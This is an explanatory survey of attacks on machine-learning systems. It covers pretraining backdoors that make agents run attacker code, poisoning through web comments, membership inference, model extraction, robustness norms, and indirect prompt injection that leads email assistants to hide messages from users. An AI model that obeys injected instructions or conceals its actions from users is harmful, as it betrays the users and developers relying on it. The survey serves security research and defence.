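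Smaller experiments gave similar results for two other behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues planted the second during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and found that increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed. But the experiment that varied model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters tested only a backdoor that makes models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure in a raw model but of limited use to most attackers. Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger on a website to make models unusable when they read it. That would be sabotage, whereas backdoors are normally used for integrity attacks.

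Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning and safety training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. It was therefore unclear whether the finding applied to finished products, or to backdoors that do anything more harmful than produce gibberish.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They targeted an agent, a language model that can take actions such as running commands on a computer. The attacker's goal was to make the agent run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token training set, then trained the models on clean data in all the later stages. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

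| Model size (parameters) | Trigger is ordinary text | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

These backdoors survived clean training and were stronger in larger models. Ordinary tests did not reveal them. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

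These runs, however, used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced this to 2,500, ten times the number that had sufficed for gibberish, the attack with the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. This was a single training run, and they did not test the more effective kind of trigger with so few documents. They also kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results cannot show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as data grows. The results do suggest that any such number depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of poisoning and found that success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not on the number of poisoned examples.

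An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that outsiders post in the comment sections of other people's web pages. About 3.4 percent of sampled pages had comments, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor material:

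$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. This estimate comes from a simulation with one openly published set of filters. Real websites may block automated posting, which would raise the number, and an attacker who chooses pages carefully might lower it.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted text could make a model favour one company over a competitor. With 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned, their largest raw model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's choice 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points. Larger models thus lost more of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. A possible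 reason is that the preference needs no trigger. It appears in ordinary conversations, so fine-tuning on them can weaken it, whereas such fine-tuning is less likely to correct behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

### Privacy: the training data

Most privacy attacks take place after deployment and need only query access. The attacker may be after the training data or the model itself.

Membership inference belongs to the first group. It began with statistics about genomic data, and researchers later applied it to machine learning. Training reduces a model's errors on the examples it learns from, so models tend to do somewhat better on those examples than on new ones. The difference can reveal which records were in the training data. An insurer or a blackmailer might want this information if the records are medical. Membership inference can also be part of attacks that recover the training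 data itself.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how dangerous such an attack is. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in a hospital's training set. An attack that correctly flags half of the members and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else produces 50 correct names and 990 wrong ones. If the false positive rate drops to 0.1 percent, the 50 correct names come with only about 10 wrong ones, and the attacker can be fairly confident about each person. Vassilev and colleagues note that at low false positive rates, one of the simplest published methods is about as precise as one that requires training thousands of stand-in models.

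Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much any one record can affect the result of a computation, puts a ceiling on these attacks. In its basic form it ensures that

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who accepts false positives at a rate of 0.1 percent can recognise at most 0.27 percent of the members. Owners often choose much larger budgets because strict ones make the results less accurate. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, and at that value $e^{\varepsilon}$ is more than 300 million, so the formula rules out almost nothing. Actual leakage may be far smaller than this worst case, which is why auditors also run membership inference attacks themselves to measure it.

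### Privacy: the model

Companies that sell access to a model through an online service usually want to keep its parameters secret. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, point out that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, so an owner whose model leaks may have no legal means of defending it. A customer can train a copy on the model's answers to queries. Attackers settle for an approximation because, according to work cited by Vassilev and colleagues, an exact copy is impossible to obtain this way, and even a copy that behaves identically is computationally infeasible in general.

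How good the approximation has to be depends on what the attacker will do with it. If $f$ is the original model, $\hat{f}$ the copy and $y_i$ the correct label for input $x_i$, the two usual measures over $N$ test inputs are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{f}(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{f}(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

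where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the equation holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a phishing detector and its copy are each right about 90 percent of pages. If they make the same mistakes, fidelity is 100 percent. If they never make the same mistake, it is 80 percent. A rival who wants to sell a similar detector needs only accuracy, and might even prefer a copy without the original's mistakes. For a phisher those mistakes are the whole point, because a page that fools the copy is useful only if it also fools the original. A third measure, transferability, captures how often that happens.

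Published research makes it hard to judge how serious extraction is. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and examined the 47 that dealt with image classifiers. Only a small minority of the 47 explicitly stated a threat model, and some of those did not follow it in their experiments. In some papers the attacker had data from the same source as the original training set, while in others the attacker had no real data. Some attackers saw only the model's chosen label, and others saw its confidence in every possible label. Many papers also left out one or more of the three measures. As a result, only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with one another. The literature shows that copying works under many conditions, but it gives much less guidance on what resources a particular attacker would need to copy a particular service.

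### What the attack is for

Attackers want a wrong label only for what it gets them. A phisher wants money, and a spy who sends an executive a forged login page wants access to a company's network. Graf and colleagues describe a third kind of attacker, who wants influence and sees future language models as a way to reach their users.

These aims determine how much effort an attack is worth. Suppose a phishing page that gets past the detector earns 200 dollars, and simple changes get 10 percent of pages through. A copy of the detector would raise that to 90 percent but costs 5,000 dollars to make. The copy adds an average of 160 dollars per page, so it pays for itself after 32 pages. If the owners retrain the detector every week and make the copy useless, a phisher who puts up ten pages a week would lose money by making one, while a phisher who puts up a thousand would profit. The spy has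 only one page, but if the executive's password is worth 100,000 dollars, the copy adds 80,000 dollars to the expected return.

Attackers may also target one property of a system to achieve a different aim. Vassilev and colleagues observe that model extraction is often a step toward other attacks. Slowing a system down can also be such a step. If a mail server delivers any message that the phishing detector has not classified in time, a phisher can get a message through by slowing the detector enough, without having to make it misclassify the message.

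Poisoning can be cheap, but it is badly suited to attackers who need quick results. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a price of about 60 dollars for poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a large public collection of images with captions. The attacker then has to wait for someone to train a model on the data and use it where its mistakes are valuable to the attacker. An intelligence service might accept the delay and uncertainty, especially if a backdoor that rarely works will get many chances. A criminal who needs money this month has simpler options. According to US prosecutors, one man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition check in a 2.5-million-dollar benefits fraud.

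## How is robustness defined mathematically, and what does the definition leave out?

Most research on robustness assumes a simple attacker who wants a wrong output and whose only restriction is a limit on how far each input may change. Such an attacker can be analyzed mathematically, but researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether it resembles real attackers.

### The standard definition

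Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measure a model's robustness by its average loss under attack. When the attacker's only restriction is a limit on size, their definition becomes

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that source. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss, the penalty for a wrong output. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of that change, and $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, is the largest size allowed. The expression is the average loss when an attacker replaces every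 input with the allowed version that has the highest loss. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the expression is the ordinary average loss.

The subscript $p$ specifies how size is measured. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, and $\ell_2$ is straight-line distance. $\ell_1$ is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. Researchers also use $\ell_0$, which counts how many numbers changed.

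The attacker tries to find the maximum inside the brackets, while the builder chooses $\theta$ to make that maximum small. Adversarial training tackles the builder's problem directly by training the model on attacked inputs. A model whose worst-case loss is close to zero is safe from every change within the budget, including those nobody has thought of yet. Earlier defences often targeted particular attacks, so their users learned little about how well they would work against new ones.

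Average loss is hard to interpret, so papers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right under the worst change within the budget:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{for every}\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\big)$$

If a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attacker can alter 300 of those so that the model mislabels them, its ordinary accuracy is 90 percent and its robust accuracy is 60 percent. Nobody can check every possible change to an image, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have. The published figure is therefore an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

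The definition made claims about robustness testable. Once researchers fix a norm and a budget, a single altered image that stays within the budget and is misclassified can show that a model is not robust on the original image. Researchers can also compare models if they agree on the images, the budget and the attacks. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) was created for such comparisons.

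Progress also became measurable. The best model that Mądry and colleagues trained on the small CIFAR-10 images got 46 percent right under their strongest attack. In *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel (2026) found on the leaderboard gets 75.28 percent right under a standard set of four attacks, which can change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

### A detector with two features

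A small example shows how much the choice of norm matters. Suppose a phishing detector measures two features of a page, $a$ and $b$, and computes the score $2a - b$, where a positive score means phishing. A page with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$ scores 0.6, and the phisher wants to lower the score to zero.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the phisher may change each feature by up to $\epsilon$. The phisher does best by lowering $a$ and raising $b$ by the full amount, which reduces the score by $2\epsilon + \epsilon = 3\epsilon$. No change below $0.6/3 = 0.2$ per feature can flip the answer. At exactly 0.2, the page has $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.6$, so its score is zero.

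Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the question is how far the page lies from the line $2a = b$, where the score is zero. That distance is

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.27$$

and the nearest point on the line is $a = 0.26$, $b = 0.52$. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the phisher does best by spending everything on $a$, which has the larger weight, and the safe radius is $0.6/2 = 0.3$.

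All three calculations use the same page and detector. With a budget of 0.25, the page counts as robust if size means straight-line distance, but not if it means the largest change to one feature. Calling a model "robust to 0.25" is therefore incomplete without the norm, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both the norm and the radius as part of the specification.

The same arithmetic helps explain why invisible changes can fool an image classifier. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier gives each number a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who moves every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.31$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.006, roughly 1/55 as large. An attacker can therefore exploit a model that relies on many weak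 features by changing all of them slightly at once.

### One model, three scores

Real models show the same dependence, sometimes dramatically. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, evaluated 30 defended image classifiers under several norms. One CIFAR-10 model, whose builders had trained it against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, had these results under the standard set of attacks, with colour values running from 0 to 1:

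| Budget | What the attacker may do | Robust accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Move every value by about 0.03 | 66.5 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Move the image a straight-line distance of 0.5 | 64.2 |
| $\ell_1$, 12 | Make changes that add up to 12 | 9.1 |

The first budget allows changes that add up to about 96, eight times as much as the third, as long as no single value changes much. The third lets the attacker switch a dozen values from fully off to fully on. Each attacker can make changes that the other can't, and protecting this model against the first gave it very little protection against the third.

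Rankings also depend on $\epsilon$. At the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, one model beat another by 71.1 to 58.9 percent, but the order reversed at larger budgets. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against $\epsilon$ and ranking models by the area under the curve. This avoids picking a single budget, but it still requires picking a norm, and the area includes budgets that may not matter to a particular owner.

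### Do attackers make small changes?

By 2018 more than fifty papers had proposed defences against small changes, many citing security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, but could not find a compelling example.

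The attackers they did find had other constraints. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping or an ugly border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a stop sign requires no knowledge of machine learning and is easier than subtly altering it to confuse self-driving cars, an attack that several papers had imagined.

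Real attackers may also choose their starting point, whereas the standard definition gives them a random input to alter. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a model is wrong about 5 percent of inputs, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has a better than even chance of finding an error. Many defences increase the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier.

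Norms also match human vision poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes most pictures a lot by any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model by Mądry and colleagues that recognises handwritten digits and had so far withstood attacks within its $\ell_\infty$ budget. When the attacker could change the background freely, as long as the digit stayed readable, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Another attack, which needed only the model's answers, found an error after a median of six queries.

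Researchers had a practical reason for studying small changes, since they need to know the right answer for the altered image. A picture of a cat that changes by a tiny amount is still a picture of a cat, so nobody has to check it, but a larger change may turn it into something else. Researchers introduced this way of testing models as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues judge that the best solutions seem not to have carried over.

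*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts that the norm-bounded attacker is "highly limited" and that passing the test does not make a model secure. It defends the test by arguing that a model fooled by small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too, since someone who may crop and repaint an image can normally also make a small change to it. *RobustBench* likewise calls this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues' objection to security claims based on passing the test is compatible with this view, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both their paper and the one by Carlini and colleagues.

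The argument works only if the real attacker can make all the small changes that the test allows. This is plausible for someone who uploads an image file, but much less so for someone who has to alter a computer program. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that changes to malware may not need to be small as long as the program keeps its malicious behaviour. In his later slides, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini says more bluntly of malware that "Lp perturbations don't matter".

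### Feature space and problem space

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain what goes wrong with programs. The *problem space* contains real objects, such as apps, documents and web pages. The *feature space* contains the lists of numbers that a model receives. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into a list $x = \varphi(z)$.

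For digital images the two spaces are almost the same, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. For Android apps they differ. The malware detector DREBIN records which of a large number of items, including permissions and web addresses, an app contains. In feature space, an attacker can remove the permission to send text messages by changing a 1 to a 0. But if the malware makes its money by sending text messages, no working version of it has the new list of features. There is also no general way to invert $\varphi$ and turn a list of features into an app.

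Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that an attack on real objects must satisfy. The attacker must have a way to make the change. The object must keep the behaviour that matters, so altered malware must still run and do its damage. The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must survive any processing before the model receives the object, such as the removal of unused code.

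Satisfying these constraints usually alters other features as well. Adding one function to an app may require adding the code that the function depends on, and the detector sees that code too. If $T$ is the alteration, $\delta^{*}$ the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ these side effects, the result is

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^{*} + \eta$$

The side effects may help the attacker or hurt, and in general nobody can calculate them in advance.

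Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack in problem space exists only if one exists in feature space, under constraints that reflect what real objects can look like. A detector that resists every permitted change to an app's features is therefore also safe from altered apps. An attack in feature space guarantees one in problem space if the attacker can produce an object with any permitted list of features, as with pixels. Otherwise, a successful attack in feature space may have no working counterpart in problem space.

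Even so, experiments by Pierazzi and colleagues give little reason to think that malware detectors are safer than feature-space tests imply. Using about 170,000 apps and an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, they evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it with apps designed to keep their malicious functions. Each app took a few minutes to generate on average. They also found that limiting the number of changed features mattered little, since malware can carry a lot of extra material and still work.

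A norm budget can thus be both too generous and too strict. It may allow a phisher to delete the login form, which would ruin the fraud, but forbid adding a thousand words that would leave the fraud intact. Unrealistic attacks can still be useful in training. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protected text, botnet and malware classifiers against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a 2025 malware-detection competition that scored attacks on feature lists and attacks on actual apps in separate tracks.

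### More realistic budgets

For images, researchers have tried to replace the norm with a measure that better reflects changes in meaning. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) introduced a benchmark with other kinds of distortion, such as snow, at several strengths. Light snow placed where it did the most harm caused more errors than heavy snow placed at random. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) keeps a numerical limit but makes the size of a change depend on its direction and on the image. Two changes of equal length can then count differently if only one moves the image towards another class.

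Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, generalise the definition. They replace $x + \delta$ with $h(x; \delta)$, where $h$ is any manipulation that preserves what matters about the input and $\delta$ contains the manipulation's settings. If $h$ rotates an image, $\delta$ is the angle. They also replace the limit on the norm with $g(\delta) \le \epsilon$, where the function $g$ is chosen for the application. For Windows programs, they choose manipulations that leave the program working, and measure the size of a change by counting the bytes that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. However, attackers do not necessarily want to keep this count low.

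Money and time are more likely to matter. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) limits what the attacker spends, and in one version allows more spending on examples that promise a larger gain. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, apply the idea of cost to phishing. They define the minimal evasion cost of a page as

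$$\mathrm{MEC}(x) = \min\{C(x \to x') : f(x') = \text{legitimate}\}$$

where $C$ adds up the cost of every edit. One unit stands for a change that a phisher can make within a day, such as tidying up a web address. Changes to the age of a domain or its traffic cost at least four units, because they take weeks.

The data covered 11,055 websites and recorded 30 features of each, with every feature marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Allagan and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier, which correctly classified 92.7 to 96.5 percent of test sites. For all four, the median cost of evasion was two units, enough to change one low-cost feature from suspicious to legitimate. Three low-cost features accounted for most of the edits.

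A better classifier may not be able to raise that cost. If a single edit costing one unit changes a classifier's verdict on half of the phishing pages it catches, the median cost cannot exceed one unit, however sophisticated the classifier is. To raise it, the classifier's owners have to remove the low-cost features or make them harder to fake. Allagan and colleagues set the costs themselves, so the figure of two units can't be read as a dollar amount. They also assumed that a phisher can edit each feature separately, which leaves out the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues describe.

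Another approach is to restrict the kind of change and drop the limit on size. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, consider attackers who may add anything to an Android app but remove nothing, since removal risks breaking the malware. They built a detector whose malware score can never fall when an app gains features. If $S$ is the original set of features and $S'$ the set after the attack, then

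$$S \subseteq S' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{score}(S) \le \text{score}(S')$$

When harmless features cannot count in an app's favour, adding any number of them to a malicious app does not help it evade detection. Herzog and colleagues tried five families of attack, including white-box attacks, and none evaded the detector. The same restriction made earlier detectors catch noticeably less malware, but the new design largely avoided that loss.

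The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise features, and Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that both are feasible. A detector could be completely secure against the attacker it was built for, who can add unlimited features, and still fail the smallest possible $\ell_0$ test because removing a single feature changes its classification.

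## What changes when the target is a language model or an agent?

An Android app has no natural measure of small change, but it is still either malicious or harmless, and a detector treats everything in it as data. Text given to a language model also lacks such a measure, and often it has no clear correct label and the model may treat it as instructions. A threat model for a language model therefore has to state who wrote each piece of text the model reads and what the model can do in response.

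### What the older definition relied on

The standard definition of robustness compares a model's output with a single correct label, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. This doesn't work for a request to summarise a report, which has many good answers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that developers of language models aim for abstract qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so even whether an attack succeeded is a matter of opinion.

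The definition also limits how far the attacker may change an input, so that the correct answer for an image stays the same. But if a developer wants a language model to refuse to explain how to build explosives, it should refuse however the user phrases the request. The attacker has no original input to stay close to, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. This can be too permissive, because a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence gets harmful output that contains only their own words.

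Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model. This would be a pointless test of an image classifier, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can easily make it inaccurate. But an attacker who wants forbidden information from a language model needs the retrained model to provide it, and doesn't care if the model gets worse at everything else.

Finally, the definition treats the input purely as data. If a phishing page contains the words "this page is safe", an ordinary detector counts them as features. A language model receives its designer's instructions, the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, and any of it might influence what the model does. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database software can block that attack by accepting commands and data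 separately. Developers can train a language model to trust some parts of its input more than others, but the model learns this distinction from examples and can get it wrong.

### Who attacks whom

The phishing detector had an owner on one side and a phisher on the other. A product built on a language model involves more parties. One company may train the model and another may build an application on it. Users then give the application tasks, and strangers write the emails, web pages and documents that it reads along the way. Any of them can attack another:

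| Attacker | Victim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Application designer, user | Supplies a model with a backdoor that survives the designer's own training |
| User | Developer, application designer | Gets a forbidden answer or extracts the designer's hidden instructions |
| User | Third party | Uses a forbidden answer to harm someone, or extracts another person's records |
| Third party | User | Puts instructions in an email that the user's assistant will read |
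| Third party | Developer | Publishes poisoned text that the developer collects for training |

Vassilev and colleagues report that, for certain models and data sets, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 percent of the designers' hidden instructions, which companies may regard as trade secrets. They also describe attacks that spread from one victim to others. A malicious email could make an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, and the recipients' assistants might do the same.

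A defence against one attacker may not work against another. An application's owner can ban users who repeatedly try to get around its restrictions, but bans don't stop a stranger who attacks by emailing one of the application's users, because the stranger doesn't need an account.

### One inbox, two attacks

Suppose a company gives its employees an assistant that summarises email, and the designer has instructed it to write in plain prose. An employee persuades it to write the summaries in rhyming verse instead. This is *direct* prompt injection, because the attacker is the person using the assistant.

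The next day, a colleague asks for an ordinary summary. One of the messages is a newsletter in which the author has asked any assistant reading it to reply in verse, and the colleague gets a poem. This is *indirect* prompt injection. The newsletter's author has never used the assistant and needs only the ability to change something the model will read, which Vassilev and colleagues call resource control. The two poems might be identical, so nobody could tell from the output alone whether the user was the attacker or the victim.

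Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a more harmful version. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. The designer can't prevent this with a simple list of forbidden actions, because marking a message as read is legitimate when the user has asked for it.

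### Why misuse became a separate goal

Vassilev and colleagues added misuse as a fourth attacker goal because the traditional three, which are to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, poorly describe cases such as a user getting a chatbot to explain something its developer has prohibited. The chatbot stays available and may not have revealed any private information. Its answer may also be accurate, which leaves integrity intact if integrity means giving correct answers, as it does for a classifier. The person harmed may be someone who has never used the chatbot.

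Developers prohibit different things, but attackers get around the restrictions in similar ways, so Vassilev and colleagues can classify the attacks without deciding which outputs are harmful. Their index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy but not under misuse.

Although one could also call misuse an integrity violation, since the developer wants the system to follow its restrictions, a separate category is useful because the victims differ. A user whose assistant has hidden an email has reason to complain once they find out, but a user who has obtained a forbidden answer is satisfied and will probably keep quiet.

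Some researchers think misuse of language models should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it, while a language model only has to refuse to explain explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into questions that look harmless.

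### From a wrong output to a wrong action

When a chatbot without tools produces a bad answer, a person still has to believe it or act on it. An agent can remove that step. Its software sends a prompt to a model, runs any tool the output requests and adds the result to the next prompt. If an injected instruction makes the model output a request to mark an email as read, the software changes the mailbox. The attacker's text remains in the prompt, so it can also affect later steps.

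Attackers can put instructions in more places when a model has tools that fetch information, and a successful instruction can do more harm if the model can also take actions. An email assistant that can only write summaries might mislead its user. If it can forward messages, it could leak them, and if it can run code, it could damage the user's computer. The model and the injected text might be the same in all three cases, so a threat model for an agent has to list its tools and permissions.

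### NIST's 2026 draft

Vassilev and colleagues gave agents two paragraphs in the 2025 edition and wrote that security research on them was in its early stages. According to a January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), research by US government staff had demonstrated the risk of agent hijacking, and organisations had begun to introduce controls such as giving agents only the permissions they need.

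On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, Special Publication 2400-102, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, according to a NIST bulletin (2026). The 2025 index had one part for predictive systems and another for generative ones, and the draft has a new index for attacks on agents. According to its abstract, the draft otherwise sorts attacks along the same lines as the 2025 edition.

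The draft also uses "SI", short for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". The abstracts of the two editions are otherwise almost identical, which suggests that NIST changed only the name and is not making a claim about how capable these systems are. The new term also appears in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced a week earlier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, refers to the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST (2026) was still using "AI" in its news releases in June.

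### Are these problems harder than image robustness?

Robustness to small image changes is still unsolved after a decade of work. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers have moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The title of their paper's 2026 conference version says the field "is not making any progress" on language models, but in the abstract they warn only that another decade of work may not produce any.

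Rando and colleagues base their argument about definitions on the lack of a correct answer and of a limit on the attacker. Their argument about solutions starts from how researchers find attacks. An image classifier's gradients show how to adjust every pixel, so a computer can search for the worst change and usually does better than a person. Words cannot be adjusted slightly in this way, and Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did. Adversarial training for images trains a model against the strongest attacks. Developers cannot easily do this for language models, so they mostly train them against known attacks. They also have no counterpart to certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within a set limit can alter the model's output.

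The mathematical proof that NIST announced in June 2026 also suggests that permanent solutions are unlikely. It extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and NIST presents it as a reason to monitor and update systems continuously.

Evaluation is harder partly because researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack worked. The judge can be wrong, and attackers may be able to fool it too. A defence that includes a filter resembling the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the attacks the judge also misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two researchers who test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

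Rando and colleagues acknowledge a more favourable interpretation, that researchers knew small image changes were a simplified problem and may simply have started working on realistic attackers, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked in 2018. This change gives up the clear measure of success that the simplified problem had. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding return to narrow, formal problems, and that those who demonstrate real vulnerabilities make clear that this is their aim.

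### What happened when 464 people tried

Dziemian and colleagues provide data for checking this argument. In their public competition, first held in late 2025, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. The attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a file, and could see the conversation up to that point. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceal what had happened in its final reply to the user.

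Participants succeeded 8,648 times and had some success against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates leave out many harmful actions because the model's reply also had to meet certain conditions, such as concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but roughly half of those did not meet the conditions.

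The design of the competition weakens the claim that injection is hard to define. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, software could check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, much as it can check whether a classifier has output the wrong label. Rando and colleagues concede that the goal of an injection is often clear. Their objection about definitions applies much better to misuse, where someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. For injection, the hard part is limiting what the attacker may write.

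The share of scenarios in which none of the tested attacks worked is a rough equivalent of robust accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 percent of attempts, but it withstood every attack in only 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 65 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in none. Rando and colleagues warn about this difference between average and worst-case security, and think the field has barely improved the latter. As with images, the 65 percent is only an upper limit.

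Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers would usually know less about the conversation and the agent's tools. That holds for access, but a more skilled attacker could exceed these rates, because they are averages that include failed experiments and attempts by beginners. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, success rates rose, ranging from 2.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 percent for Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. An attacker who can collect attacks that have worked on a strong model is therefore much more dangerous than the competition averages suggest.

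### Are newer models more resistant?

Of the rerun attacks, 16 percent succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports the view that models are improving, but the comparison favours the newer model because the set included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

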